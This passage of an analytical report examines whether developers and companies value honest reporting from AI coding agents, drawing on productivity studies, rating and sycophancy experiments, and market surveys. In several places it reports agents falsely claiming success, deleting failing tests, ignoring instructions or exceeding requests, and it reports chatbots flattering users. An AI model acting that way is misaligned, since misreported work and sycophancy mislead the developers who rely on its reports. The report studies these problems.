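Developers' interest in Copilot changed quickly during the Microsoft trial. Only 8.5% of those offered access signed up in the first two weeks, and across all three companies some 30–40% never tried it. Microsoft ended its trial early, in April 2023, because developers in the comparison group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted access too. Almost none of them had been able to use Copilot at work, so they were relying on its reputation or on what colleagues told them. Buyers can also learn about an agent's honesty secondhand, but only if someone has noticed how honest it is and talks about it.

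Cui and colleagues also found that developers with Copilot compiled their code 38% more often. They suggest that some developers may have been accepting suggestions and then compiling to see whether they worked. If so, some of the extra compilations were checks rather than ordinary progress, but the count alone doesn't show how many.

More recent studies cover agents, though they aren't randomised. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (changes accepted into the main code) per engineer within a year. By April 2026 active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

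He and colleagues don't attribute all of that to AI. Their preferred estimate is a 46% increase, based on comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. Two other methods gave only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so some of the increase may reflect who adopted it and when. The company also gave developers unlimited use of the tools, which makes it an unusually favourable case.

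The changes in code review are more informative about honesty. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at around half. If the volume and review figures start at roughly the same time, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

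Under the cost model, truthful reports become more valuable to a company as its people check less. Nothing in He and colleagues' account suggests that this company sought such reports. It mostly made up for the reduced checking with automated reviewers, which examine the code itself and so partly replace an honest summary. Its target also counted a merged pull request the same whether or not the agent described it accurately. A manager who goes by that number has no reason to prefer an honest agent unless false reports eventually lower the number.

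False claims by coding agents don't seem to have damaged code quality so far. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The automated reviews may have caught the worst false claims. There may also be damage that nobody has found yet.

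The company was willing to pay a lot for extra output from its developers. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and the cost of the tools per pull request rose more than tenfold. The spending is weaker evidence of what the developers would have chosen themselves, because management had told them to use the tool more. He and colleagues give harsher examples of such pressure, including the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools.

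Merged pull requests are still not finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer a year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone:

| Measure of output | Increase after adopting all three kinds of tool |
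|---|---|
| Commits | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 30% |

Lines of code rose to about 17 times their earlier level. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase. The study is observational, and developers may adopt a tool just before a busy period. The researchers found no sign that adopters' activity was already rising faster before adoption, and similar tests on coding tools without AI helped validate the method.

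They attribute this to software needing several kinds of work in sequence, some of which AI speeds up much more than others. Suppose a feature takes six hours to write and four hours to review and release. If an agent cuts the writing to one hour, the total falls from ten hours to five. Doubling the agent's speed would then save only half an hour, while halving the review and release time would save two hours.

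This is a good reason for developers to want honest reports more as agents become faster. Its strength depends on how much of those four hours is spent checking whether the agent's claims are true. Reviewers also judge whether a feature is a good idea and whether it fits the rest of the program, and they would still have to do both if the agent's report were truthful. Demirer and colleagues don't break the human work down into these tasks.

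The gap between commits and releases may also help explain why developers feel so productive. They see the commits every day, but it is much harder to notice that a release came no sooner than it otherwise would have.

### A trial that varies honesty

All of these researchers compared having an AI tool with not having it, or having more of it with having less. A trial of honest reporting would give everyone an agent and change only what it reported. It could work like this:

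1. The researchers run one agent in two versions, with the same model writing the code in both. In the corrected version, a separate program compares the agent's final message with the session log and rewrites any claim that the log doesn't support. In the ordinary version, developers see the message as the agent wrote it.
2. They assign developers to one version at random for several weeks. METR's method of assigning each task separately would work badly here, because people can't learn to rely on an agent's reports if the reports are accurate only on some days.
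3. They tell half of each group how often its version's reports are true, and leave the other half to find out.
4. They measure how long the work takes, including repairs in later weeks, and how much of the agent's work each developer checks. Independent engineers then look for faults that the developers missed.
5. At the end, each developer chooses an agent to use for the next month. One option has corrected reports but a weaker model, and the other has ordinary reports and a stronger model. The gap in capability varies from person to person, so that the researchers can estimate how much capability people will give up.

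No participant would have to work without AI, which would avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. The researchers would only leave in place false claims that agents already make, not add new ones, and participants could agree to this in advance.

The first four steps would measure how much time honest reports save, and whether developers notice the difference without being told. If developers who were told checked less and finished sooner, but those who weren't told kept checking everything, honesty would be valuable but buyers could easily overlook its value. Only the last step would measure what users are willing to give up. It would also give their answers a real consequence, similar to METR's suggestion that future surveys take away some respondents' AI access for a month.

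The trial would have to be large. In METR's first trial, 246 tasks gave an estimate with a margin of about 18 percentage points either way. METR's developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. If corrected reports saved all of that time, researchers would still need about 1,000 equally variable tasks just to reduce the margin to 9 points, the size of the effect. They would need more tasks if they assigned whole developers instead of single tasks to each condition. A company with thousands of developers could run such a trial more easily than a university could.

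Developers might save time with corrected reports and still choose the stronger model, either because they care more about capability or because they misjudged how much time they saved, as developers in METR's 2025 study did. Researchers could test which explanation is right by showing half of the developers their measured times before they choose.

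## Experiments in which people choose between AI answers

Besides productivity trials, researchers have run smaller experiments in which people rate, accept or choose between AI answers. Most participants were members of the public using a chatbot, not programmers. Their judgments are still relevant because users of coding agents also have to assess the agent's closing message before they know whether it is true. But programmers can run the tests, usually know more about the subject, and may have to live with the result for months, so the size of an effect among chatbot users is a poor guide to its size among developers.

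### What people say they value and what they rate highly

PRISM is a public dataset of conversations from late 2023. Participants first said how important various qualities of AI answers were to them. In each conversation, up to four language models answered the same opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the stated priorities of 1,396 people with their ratings of 29,347 answers.

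On average, participants rated the importance of "factual and informative" answers at 88.7 out of 100, just below helpful and relevant ones at 89.6. Chen and colleagues then estimated how features of the text correlated with ratings, comparing answers to the same message and controlling for which model wrote them.

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating per standard deviation of the feature |
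|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 points |
| Closeness in meaning to the user's message | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Freedom from obvious writing defects | +1.58 |
| Cautions and caveats | +0.05 |

Length, formatting, refusals, praise and a positive tone together explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as seven text measures designed to match the qualities covered in the survey. The survey did not cover length, formatting or refusals.

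The study can't show that people ask for facts but reward long answers, because its text measure of factuality counts numbers and capitalised words. "The Battle of Waterloo took place in Portugal in 1915" would score the same as the correct version, with Belgium and 1815. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were true, so we don't know whether participants rewarded true ones. Preferring longer answers can also be reasonable, since they often contain more information. At least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, compared with 7% who asked for a shorter one.

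A second result makes people look more consistent. Chen and colleagues also described each model by how other participants had perceived it. People who prioritized a quality more tended to give higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it. The link disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality. Models that seemed good on one quality usually seemed good on the others, which makes the qualities hard to separate, but a weaker link remained after the researchers removed the effect of this general impression.

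People who say that facts matter to them therefore seem to favour models that come across as factual. But longer answers also came across as more factual, whether or not they were. A developer who wants truthful reports might likewise reward a report that looks careful, with a heading for each change and a paragraph about testing. This study doesn't show whether developers do that. If they do, a vendor that trains its agent on their ratings could make its reports more convincing without making them more truthful.

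### Confident and agreeable answers

Earlier research had already raised concerns about ratings. According to Chen and colleagues, Hosking and colleagues found in 2024 that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are, and Sharma and colleagues found that people prefer answers that agree with them. This preference for agreement rewards sycophancy, which means flattering users and favouring what they already seem to think. A false claim of success may have a similar appeal, because users hope to hear that the work is done.

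A more recent experiment suggests this preference has limits. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave each of about 1,500 American adults ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone, after chatting with an ordinary chatbot, or after chatting with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

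Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. The extra instruction increased this to 77%. On average, the ordinary chatbot still moved people away from their initial leaning, and it made their answers more accurate where a correct answer existed. The more sycophantic version did not significantly change how far apart people's decisions were. In a separate survey of 249 researchers, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further toward their initial leaning.

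The experiment also measured demand by asking participants after each chat whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation. For a randomly chosen 1% of participants, one of these choices took effect, so everyone had a small reason to answer truthfully. Participants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the more sycophantic chatbot again. They also rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

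Conlon and Schwardmann also randomly varied the underlying model. People were 5.6 points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o. The newer model raised demand nearly four times as much as the extra sycophancy lowered it. If the two effects simply add up, people would still have chosen the newer model with the extra sycophancy about four points more often than the older one without it.

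This experiment is only a rough comparison of candour with capability. The 1.5-point effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and GPT-5.2 may differ from GPT-4o in style as well as capability. The sycophantic chatbot mostly chose which arguments to emphasise, which is different from claiming to have run a test that never happened. The experiment also had no chatbot that was less sycophantic than usual, so it shows that people didn't want more flattery than they already get, but not that they would have preferred less.

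Before some decisions, participants also said whether they would rather have the AI's help now or save it for a later decision. They wanted it more often for complex problems and problems with a correct answer, and they tended to ask for it on decisions where they later found the chat useful. There was no sign that they sought help where the chatbot would push them further towards the option they already favoured. Most programming tasks are complex and have answers that either work or don't, so developers may also choose their tools mainly by how useful they expect them to be.

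Other studies are less reassuring. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that people were less willing to repair a personal conflict after talking to a sycophantic AI than after talking to one designed to be the opposite. Sun and Wang found in 2026 that agreement without flattery increased trust. This second result may be more relevant to coding agents, because a report such as "Fixed, all tests pass" contains no flattery.

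### Hedged answers and the ability to catch errors

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes an experiment that put people in much the same position as someone reading a coding agent's report. It used recordings in which a person told an AI which puzzle pieces to place but couldn't see the board. After each move, the AI wrote a message about what it had done. The participants, 210 UK residents, read these exchanges as if they were the person giving instructions. They judged how likely the AI was to have picked the right piece and said whether they would accept the move. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

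Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | Average judged chance of being right | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus an exact description of the piece | 67% | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with doubts that the researchers added to about half of the wrong moves | 56% | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubts added according to the AI's own uncertainty | 62% | 60% | 50% |
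| The original message and the board itself | 54% | 65% | 30% |

People who saw only the original messages accepted right and wrong moves equally often. With an exact description, people could compare the chosen piece with the instruction, and they accepted far fewer wrong moves.

When the researchers added doubts to wrong moves, participants judged the AI's moves less likely to be right overall, which was an improvement because they had been far too optimistic. They also told right moves from wrong ones much better than people who saw only the original messages, but part of that gain came from the description. Compared with the description alone, adding doubts led participants to accept fewer wrong moves, though the difference was only just statistically significant, and it did not significantly improve how well their ratings separated right moves from wrong ones.

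The researchers also knew which moves were wrong, so they could attach these doubts to exactly those moves. When they used the AI's own uncertainty instead, the doubts applied to 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. People who saw the doubts accepted the 13 right moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% for people who saw the same moves without them.

Out of 100 moves, 36 of them right, someone who sees only the descriptions would accept about 28 right moves and 37 wrong ones. Someone who also sees the AI's own doubts would accept about 22 right moves and 32 wrong ones. That is four or five fewer wrong moves, but also six or seven fewer right ones. These differences could be due to chance, but they illustrate the problem of false alarms in the cost model.

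The results suggest that specific statements are a safer form of honesty for a coding agent than general doubts. "I changed how the discount is subtracted and did not run the tests" gives the developer something to compare with the request. The session log also shows whether the agent ran the tests, so the agent can report this accurately even if it estimates its own uncertainty poorly.

Participants never chose between the five versions, so the study doesn't show whether they would prefer the ones that improved their judgments. The AI sounded much less confident when it expressed doubts (59 out of 100) than when it gave only the description (86). If raters prefer assertive answers, they may mark down the messages that would have helped them most. Poelitz and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues' argument that training on human feedback can make models overconfident by penalising expressions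 of uncertainty.

They also summarise two earlier experiments. Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people less likely to accept an AI's answers but no better at telling which were correct. Rechkemmer and Yin found in 2022 that an AI's observed accuracy influenced people's acceptance of its answers more than its stated confidence did. Users may therefore start to value an agent's warnings only after seeing them turn out to be right.

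### How choices yield a trade-off rate

A discrete choice experiment can estimate how much of one quality people would give up for another. Respondents repeatedly choose between options that differ in several attributes. The researchers then assign each attribute a weight and add up the weights to get each option's overall appeal, *V*. In the standard model, the chance of choosing option A over option B is

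exp(*V*<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(*V*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*V*<sub>B</sub>)),

so people usually pick the more appealing option, but not always. The researchers find the weights that best fit the observed choices, and the ratio of two weights is the trade-off rate.

Suppose developers' choices imply a weight of 0.05 for each percentage point of tasks completed and 0.01 for each percentage point of failures that the agent admits. One agent completes 80% of tasks and admits 90% of its failures, so its appeal is 0.05 × 80 + 0.01 × 90, or 4.9. Another completes 90% of tasks and admits none of its failures, so its appeal is 4.5. The model predicts that about 60% of choices will go to the first agent.

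The trade-off rate is 0.01 divided by 0.05, or 0.2, so each additional percentage point of admitted failures is worth 0.2 points of task success. Admitting 90% of failures is therefore worth 18 points, and the honest agent would be more attractive as long as it completed more than 72% of tasks.

Asking people to rank their priorities can't produce such a number. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) asked users to rank speed, correctness, coding standards, privacy, security and customisation in a questionnaire where honest reporting could appear only under "other". Even if honest reporting had been listed and ranked second, we wouldn't know how much less it mattered to users than their top priority.

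*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a discrete choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each participant imagined using AI for medical treatment, a loan application or education, and chose 11 times between two systems. Each system displayed four of 11 ethical principles. Privacy had the largest weight (0.226), followed by justice and fairness (0.176) and transparency (0.155). These weights are relative to solidarity, which the researchers set at zero.

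These weights are small. If two systems differed only in that one offered transparency and the other solidarity, the model predicts that 54% of choices would go to the transparent one. But the weights are averages, and participants differed widely. Carroll and colleagues sorted participants by their patterns of choice. In the largest group, 47% of participants, choices hardly depended on any principle except, slightly, responsibility. In the next largest, 32% of participants, transparency had a weight of 0.42, which would raise the predicted share from 54% to about 60%.

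Carroll and colleagues suggest that the largest group may trust institutions to oversee AI. Some of its members may also have clicked through the choices without much thought, which would produce the same pattern. Either way, a study of developers should look for separate groups, because if half of the developers would give up a lot for honest reports and the other half would give up nothing, an average could describe almost nobody.

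Transparency is the closest of the 11 principles to honest reporting, but it mainly concerns whether people can understand how a system reaches its decisions. The options also included no price or measure of performance, so the experiment can't show how much capability anyone would give up for any principle.

### Making people pay for their answers

The choices in Carroll and colleagues' experiment were hypothetical. Economists can give people a reason to answer truthfully with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. A participant states the most they would pay, and the researchers then draw a price at random. If the price is no higher than that amount, the participant buys at the drawn price. Otherwise, they buy nothing.

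If using an AI tool is worth 30 cents to someone, their best bid is 30 cents. If they bid 20 cents and the price turns out to be 25, they miss a purchase that would have left them 5 cents better off. If they bid 40 cents and the price is 35, they overpay by 5 cents.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants made such bids for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 if they succeeded. *PRISM-X* (2026) used a similar method for weekly subscriptions to four AI assistants and set the price at the cost of providing the service. Either design could measure how much people would pay for honesty if the tools differed only in that respect.

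The closest existing design for coding agents is in *Creative destruction* (2026), where participants build three computer games with an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. They earn a bonus equal to what another participant will pay to play the finished game instead of a basic version, up to $1. Before and after each of the agent's replies, they state how much they would pay to continue designing, and each answer has a 1% chance of counting.

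These repeated bids would show how much a reply changed the value of continuing. But participants must play the current version for at least ten seconds before sending another message, so they often discover an obvious false claim almost at once. An experiment on honest reporting would have to make checking optional or include faults that take longer to find. It could then compare what people would pay to continue just after reading a false claim of success and after discovering the fault.

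### A choice experiment for coding agents

A brief search of the literature in October 2026 found no choice experiment that prices a coding agent's honesty against its success rate. Such an experiment could ask developers to choose between pairs of agents that differ in these attributes:

| Attribute | Possible levels |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 70%, 80% or 90% |
| Failures that the agent admits | None, half or nine in ten |
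| Completed tasks that it wrongly reports as doubtful | None or one in ten |
| Tasks in which it makes unrequested changes | None, one in 20 or one in five |
| Waiting time per task | 5 or 15 minutes |
| Monthly price | $20, $60 or $100 |

The price would let researchers express the value of the other attributes in dollars. Separate rows for admitted failures and false alarms would show whether developers want accurate warnings or simply like a cautious agent. The researchers could also vary how the agent reports a problem, for example with a plain sentence, a test result or a numerical score. *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a study of 56 experienced developers and seven design-session participants, found that developers particularly wanted more control over features such as confidence scores. But the puzzle experiment suggests that badly placed doubts can do more harm than good,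 so the options should include how often the warnings are right.

The researchers should let the value of admitting failures depend on the agent's success rate, instead of fixing it as the simple model does. An agent that admits nine in ten of its failures gives 27 useful warnings per 100 tasks if it completes 70% of them, but only nine if it completes 90%.

Researchers should also vary the imagined task. Half the respondents could choose an agent to build a web page whose faults they would see immediately, and half could choose one for a tax calculation whose faults might take months to appear. If the cost model is right about how developers reason, the second group should give up more task success for honest reports. If both groups give the same answers, respondents may be reacting to the word "honest" without thinking about how a false report would affect them.

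Finally, developers in the experiment would know exactly how often each agent admits its failures, which real buyers learn late if at all. The experiment would measure how much developers value honesty when they have this information. A second version could show respondents only each agent's success rate and ten of its past reports, some of them false, and let them pay a small fee to check any report. The share who paid would indicate how many developers would look for an honest agent without being told which agents are honest.

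## Switching between coding products and what buyers pay for

No choice experiment has measured how much buyers would pay for honesty in a coding agent, so the closest evidence is what developers and their employers use and buy. Developers switched products quickly in 2026, so a vendor with a bad reputation could have lost customers quickly. But the reasons people give for switching are mostly capability, price and usage limits. It is hard to tell whether they care less about honest reporting or just find it harder to compare between products.

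### How fast shares move

JetBrains has the most useful figures because it ran two large surveys of professional developers within a few months. *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) covers more than 10,000 developers surveyed in January 2026, and *AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers more than 15,000 surveyed between May and July.

| Product | Used at work, January 2026 | Used at work, May–July 2026 |
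|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |

JetBrains describes Copilot's fall from 29% to 21% as a change over a year, but Copilot was still at 29% in January, so the whole fall seems to have happened after that.

Claude Code and Codex gained a combined 34 percentage points, while Copilot and Cursor lost 14. Net departures from Copilot and Cursor therefore can't account for most of the growth. Many developers probably added a product or started using their first one.

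Some of Codex's gain may also have come from OpenAI customers who switched from the ChatGPT chatbot, rather than from other vendors' customers. In January, 28% of developers used the chatbot for coding at work. By the later survey that had fallen to 17%, according to IT之家. Between the two surveys, OpenAI launched a desktop app for Codex and promoted it inside ChatGPT.

JetBrains used a different survey for each date, so differences between the samples could explain a change of a few points, but almost certainly not a doubling. JetBrains also has an interest in the results, because it sells its own agent and builds rival agents into its programming tools. It wants developers to mix products, and its conclusion that "product excellence now outweighs ecosystem lock-in" supports that.

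Usage levels vary a lot between surveys. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports an April survey of 1,100 people, in which 61% had used Copilot in the previous six months and 51% had used Claude Code. IT Brew's *The most popular AI coding tools right now* gives figures from Jellyfish, which sells software for managing engineering teams and so is also an interested source. Among its 636 respondents, 39% used Claude Code, 35% Google's Gemini Code Assist and 31% Copilot. Changes within one survey series are more reliable than comparisons between different surveys.

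In Stack Overflow's main 2026 survey, 75% of respondents used Anthropic's language models and 74% used OpenAI's, but 49% wanted to use Anthropic's in 2027 and only 32% wanted to use OpenAI's, according to ITmedia (2026), the publisher of @IT. If the same people answered both questions, at least 26% used Anthropic's models but didn't want to use them the next year, compared with at least 42% for OpenAI's. These people may have been disappointed, or they may just have ticked fewer boxes in the second list, though that makes it harder to explain why the drop was larger for OpenAI.

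A year earlier, OpenAI was ahead on a similar question. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 51.2% of respondents wanted to use OpenAI's GPT models and 33.3% wanted to use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. That survey listed individual models and the 2026 figures are for whole companies, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, OpenAI seems to have lost the lead within a year, though neither survey's figures show why.

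### How cheap it is to try a rival

Most developers use more than one AI tool. *We're All Juggling 4 AI Tools Now and Pretending That's Normal* (Chris, 2026) cites a survey by The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, in which 70% of more than 900 respondents used two to four AI tools and another 15% used five or more. In Stack Overflow's survey, 75% and 74% of respondents had used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, respectively, so at least 49% must have used both.

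Many of these tools are chatbots, though, and using two coding agents seems to be less common. The usage shares JetBrains reports for seven products, including its own, add up to 110%, and 90% of professional developers use an agent at least weekly. If all of those developers use at least one of the seven, no more than 20% of developers can use two or more. The overlap was larger among the 99 experienced agent users Huang and colleagues surveyed in 2025. Claude Code had 58 users, Copilot 53 and Cursor 51, so at least 32 people used more than one of the three.

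Developers seem willing to try new tools. ITmedia's *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？* (2026) reports that only 23% of respondents to JetBrains' survey had no plan to try a new AI tool in the following year. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 36 people had started using agents partly out of curiosity after hearing about them from colleagues or influencers. A product's reputation for honesty could spread the same way if users noticed that honesty and talked about it.

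Moving everyday work to a new agent takes more effort than trying it. In *Quick impressions*, Ghinda (2026) describes a week of using Codex more than Claude Code. He had built up instructions for Claude that he had never copied to Codex, and he still opened Claude when something felt urgent. He said he did this because Claude was familiar, and that he wasn't claiming it was better.

### The reasons people give

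Few polls report how many people give each reason for choosing a coding product, and the most relevant one is small. News Anyway's *Claude Code vs Codex* (2026) summarises a poll in which the technology site ZDNET asked 138 developers which of the two products they used and why. They responded through services that connect journalists with people willing to be quoted, so they aren't a representative sample. About three quarters used Claude Code, a little over a third used Codex, and 22% used both.

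There are also several published accounts of developers switching:

- In April 2026, ZDNet Korea's *"클로드서 코덱스로 갈아탄다"* (2026) described developers leaving Claude Code for Codex because of security incidents at Anthropic, outages, and a new model that seemed to use more tokens (the units of text by which vendors meter use) for the same work.
- Webnews' *Codex supera Claude Code*, which follows an article in How-To Geek, attributes Codex's gains to more solid answers, looser limits and new features, at a time when some users felt that Claude's answers had got worse.
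- caleb.software's *Goodbye Claude, Hello Pi* (2026) explains one developer's move in September to Pi, a different harness. His complaints include Claude Code's own format for instruction files, its faulty connection to his code editor and its constant changes.
- By 1 October, users were moving back from Codex to Claude Code, according to Schmalbach (2026), in *Codex Users Are Fleeing to Claude Code*. OpenAI had just halved the usage allowance on one of its expensive plans and added a $500 plan, a week after Anthropic released a new model.

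| Kind of reason | Share of ZDNET's 138 developers | Accounts of switching that emphasise it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 14% (handles a large codebase), 9% (plans before editing), 9% (code quality) | Webnews, Schmalbach |
| Price | 7%, counted together with usage limits | ZDNet Korea, Schmalbach |
| Usage limits | See price | Webnews, Schmalbach |
| Integration and features | No figure | Webnews, caleb.software |
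| Security and outages | No figure | ZDNet Korea, Webnews |
| Truthful reports | No figure | None |

In ZDNET's poll, up to 32% of respondents gave a reason related to capability, and 7% mentioned price and limits. News Anyway listed only the most common answers, so a few people may have mentioned truthful reports, but that can't have been a leading reason.

The 7% preferred Codex partly because they thought it had no weekly cap on use. But News Anyway also notes that OpenAI's help pages describe a weekly limit. If some buyers are wrong about a published limit, they are unlikely to know how often an agent's claims are true.

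Surveys with fixed answers tend to hide any demand for honest reports. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) had engineers rank their concerns about AI coding assistants. The options were quality, readability, maintainability, security, dependency, learning curve and "other". *Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE* (2026) sorts feedback from Cursor's users, and its category for comparisons with rival assistants covers quality of assistance, speed, fit with the user's workflow, and price. Someone who left Cursor over false reports would probably appear in these results as wanting better quality.

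People do complain about honesty and scope when they write freely. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new AI models, paraphrases ten complaints about Claude 4. One is that the agent kept removing failing tests, another that it did whatever it wanted and then asked forgiveness, and a third that it often ignored the user's instruction file. Four others are about usage limits or shortened context. The researchers chose these as examples, so the counts don't show how common each complaint was.

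Ghinda noticed that the two leading products differed in scope discipline. In his experience, Claude went beyond the request and guessed what he might want, while Codex did as it was told but stopped at the first sign that it might be done. He liked some of Codex's restraint, such as its use of fewer code comments. But the more restrained agent may also leave more of the work to the user, so a buyer who compares the two isn't choosing on scope discipline alone.

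Satisfaction scores don't show why users prefer a product either. In January, Claude Code had a satisfaction rate of 91% in JetBrains' survey and a score of 54 for how likely users were to recommend it, on a scale from −100 to 100. It ranked highest on both measures. According to the website COR Summit, 46% of respondents to the Pragmatic Engineer's survey named Claude Code as the tool they loved most, compared with 19% for Cursor and 9% for Copilot. A high score could reflect good code, honest reports or a pleasant manner, and it doesn't show that false claims are rare. Most of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed used Claude Code, and false claims of completion were still among their most common complaints.

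The products people buy with their own money are somewhat better evidence, because no employer chooses for them. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026), a blog summary of the State of AI survey, reports that developers used ChatGPT most but that Claude was the model they most often paid for themselves. It also reports that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the most disliked, and that many respondents had moral or political objections to it. So some developers judge AI products by more than their usefulness, but these objections aren't about whether Grok reports its work truthfully.

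### Who chooses the product

Employers, especially large companies, may pay for a different agent from the one their developers prefer. In January, 40% of developers in companies with more than 5,000 employees used Copilot at work, compared with 29% of all developers. In the Pragmatic Engineer's survey, 56% of respondents at companies with more than 10,000 employees used Copilot, while 75% of those at the smallest companies used Claude Code. COR Summit attributes the difference to slow procurement, existing contracts with GitHub, and IT departments that prefer Microsoft's products.

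Employees of AI vendors don't always use their employer's product. Blind, an anonymous network for verified employees, polled 1,215 US professionals, most of them software engineers, in December 2025. Among those at Meta, 50% used Claude more than any other model and 8% used Meta AI most, according to SoylentNews (2026). At Microsoft, 34% mainly used Claude and 32% Copilot, while at Google 57% mainly used Gemini. The figures don't include respondents' reasons for their choices.

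Orosz (2026), in *Deepdive*, describes how ten technology companies chose their tools. At those with fewer than about 60 engineers, developers tried a tool for a couple of weeks and the company kept it if they liked it. One startup with five engineers first tried Korbit, a program that reviews code. The engineers stopped trusting its comments and started ignoring them, so the company tried a rival, CodeRabbit, which they liked within a few days.

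This is the clearest case here of a buyer dropping an AI product because people stopped believing what it told them. But the product was a code reviewer, whose whole output is claims about the code, and an engineer can check each one by reading the lines it refers to. A coding agent's report is only a small part of what the customer gets, and it takes longer to check. The reviewer's comments also seemed wrong or unhelpful, which is closer to poor capability than to misreporting.

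A short trial could favour the less honest agent. Suppose a team gives 20 tasks to each of the two agents from the cost model. On average, agent A fails four and admits nearly all of them straight away. Agent B fails two and reports success on all 20. There is about a 12% chance that B makes no false claim in 20 tasks. If the team notices only half of B's false claims within the two weeks, the chance that B appears never to fail rises to about 36%.

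Larger companies in Orosz's account chose tools more on contracts, security, compliance and price. At a software company with 150 engineers, the leadership gave Copilot to anyone who asked, probably because the company was already a Microsoft customer. It could not then approve any other tool for six months. A senior engineer there was sure that some developers were paying for unapproved tools themselves, and the company's spending would not show that preference.

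At a cloud company with 300 engineers, executives resisted moving from Copilot at $40 a month per developer to Cursor at $65. Claude's team plan would have cost about $150. If an hour of a developer's time costs the company $75, the extra $25 a month for Cursor pays for 20 minutes of that time. In the cost model with L = 10, one flagged failure saves nine hours. The price difference should hardly have mattered if one product had reported its failures much more reliably, but the executives could see the price on an invoice and had no comparable figure for the hours saved. The principal engineer in charge of AI tools said he had no measure of the tools' value that he trusted.

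Employers often measure how much coding agents are used, which reveals little about whether the agents' reports are true. ITmedia reports that 51% of technical managers in JetBrains' survey said their organisation tracked token use, while 28% said it tracked time saved. When asked which measures were most useful, 30% included token use and 39% included time saved. A false report could increase token use, because the agent uses more tokens when someone sends it back to repair the work.

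A public technology company with 700 engineers demanded that every tool "move a metric", and approved tools faster when the metric was one it already cared about. An agent's honest reporting could help a vendor meet that demand if the metric was hours of rework or defects found after release, but not if the company counted merged code.

Buyers can measure the quality of an AI product's claims. WeTravel, one of Orosz's ten companies, had five engineers score about 100 comments from AI code reviewers on five dimensions, from −3 to +3, and concluded that no product suited its code. A large financial company scored about 450 comments by Copilot, Claude and Cursor, and found that Cursor's were the most precise. The same method would work for coding agents. Before signing a contract, a buyer could have engineers check each claim in the closing messages from 100 tasks against the session logs and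 count the false ones.

### Audit logs and permissions

It is hard to find public contract terms that require a coding agent to report its work accurately. The security and compliance reviews that Orosz describes are the closest thing to a formal requirement, but the companies don't mention accurate reporting among their demands. Buyers seem more likely to ask for controls on what an agent may do. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 60% of respondents blocked agents from making system changes without approval.

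Vendors evidently expect to sell such controls. JetBrains advertises JetBrains Central as a way for companies to govern agents from several vendors in one place. But the advertising doesn't show that companies buy the product, and JetBrains benefits if they believe they need another layer of software around their agents.

A permission rule enforces part of scope discipline, since an agent that can't open the payment code can't make unrequested changes to it. An audit log doesn't stop an agent from misreporting, but it makes the agent's claims easier to check later. Someone still has to check them, and a company may buy a log to investigate security incidents without ever comparing it with the agent's summaries. Paying for permissions or audit logs is some evidence that buyers want trustworthy behaviour, since both prepare them for an agent whose word they can't rely on, but it isn't evidence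 that they would accept a less capable agent.

### Did any product win by being more honest?

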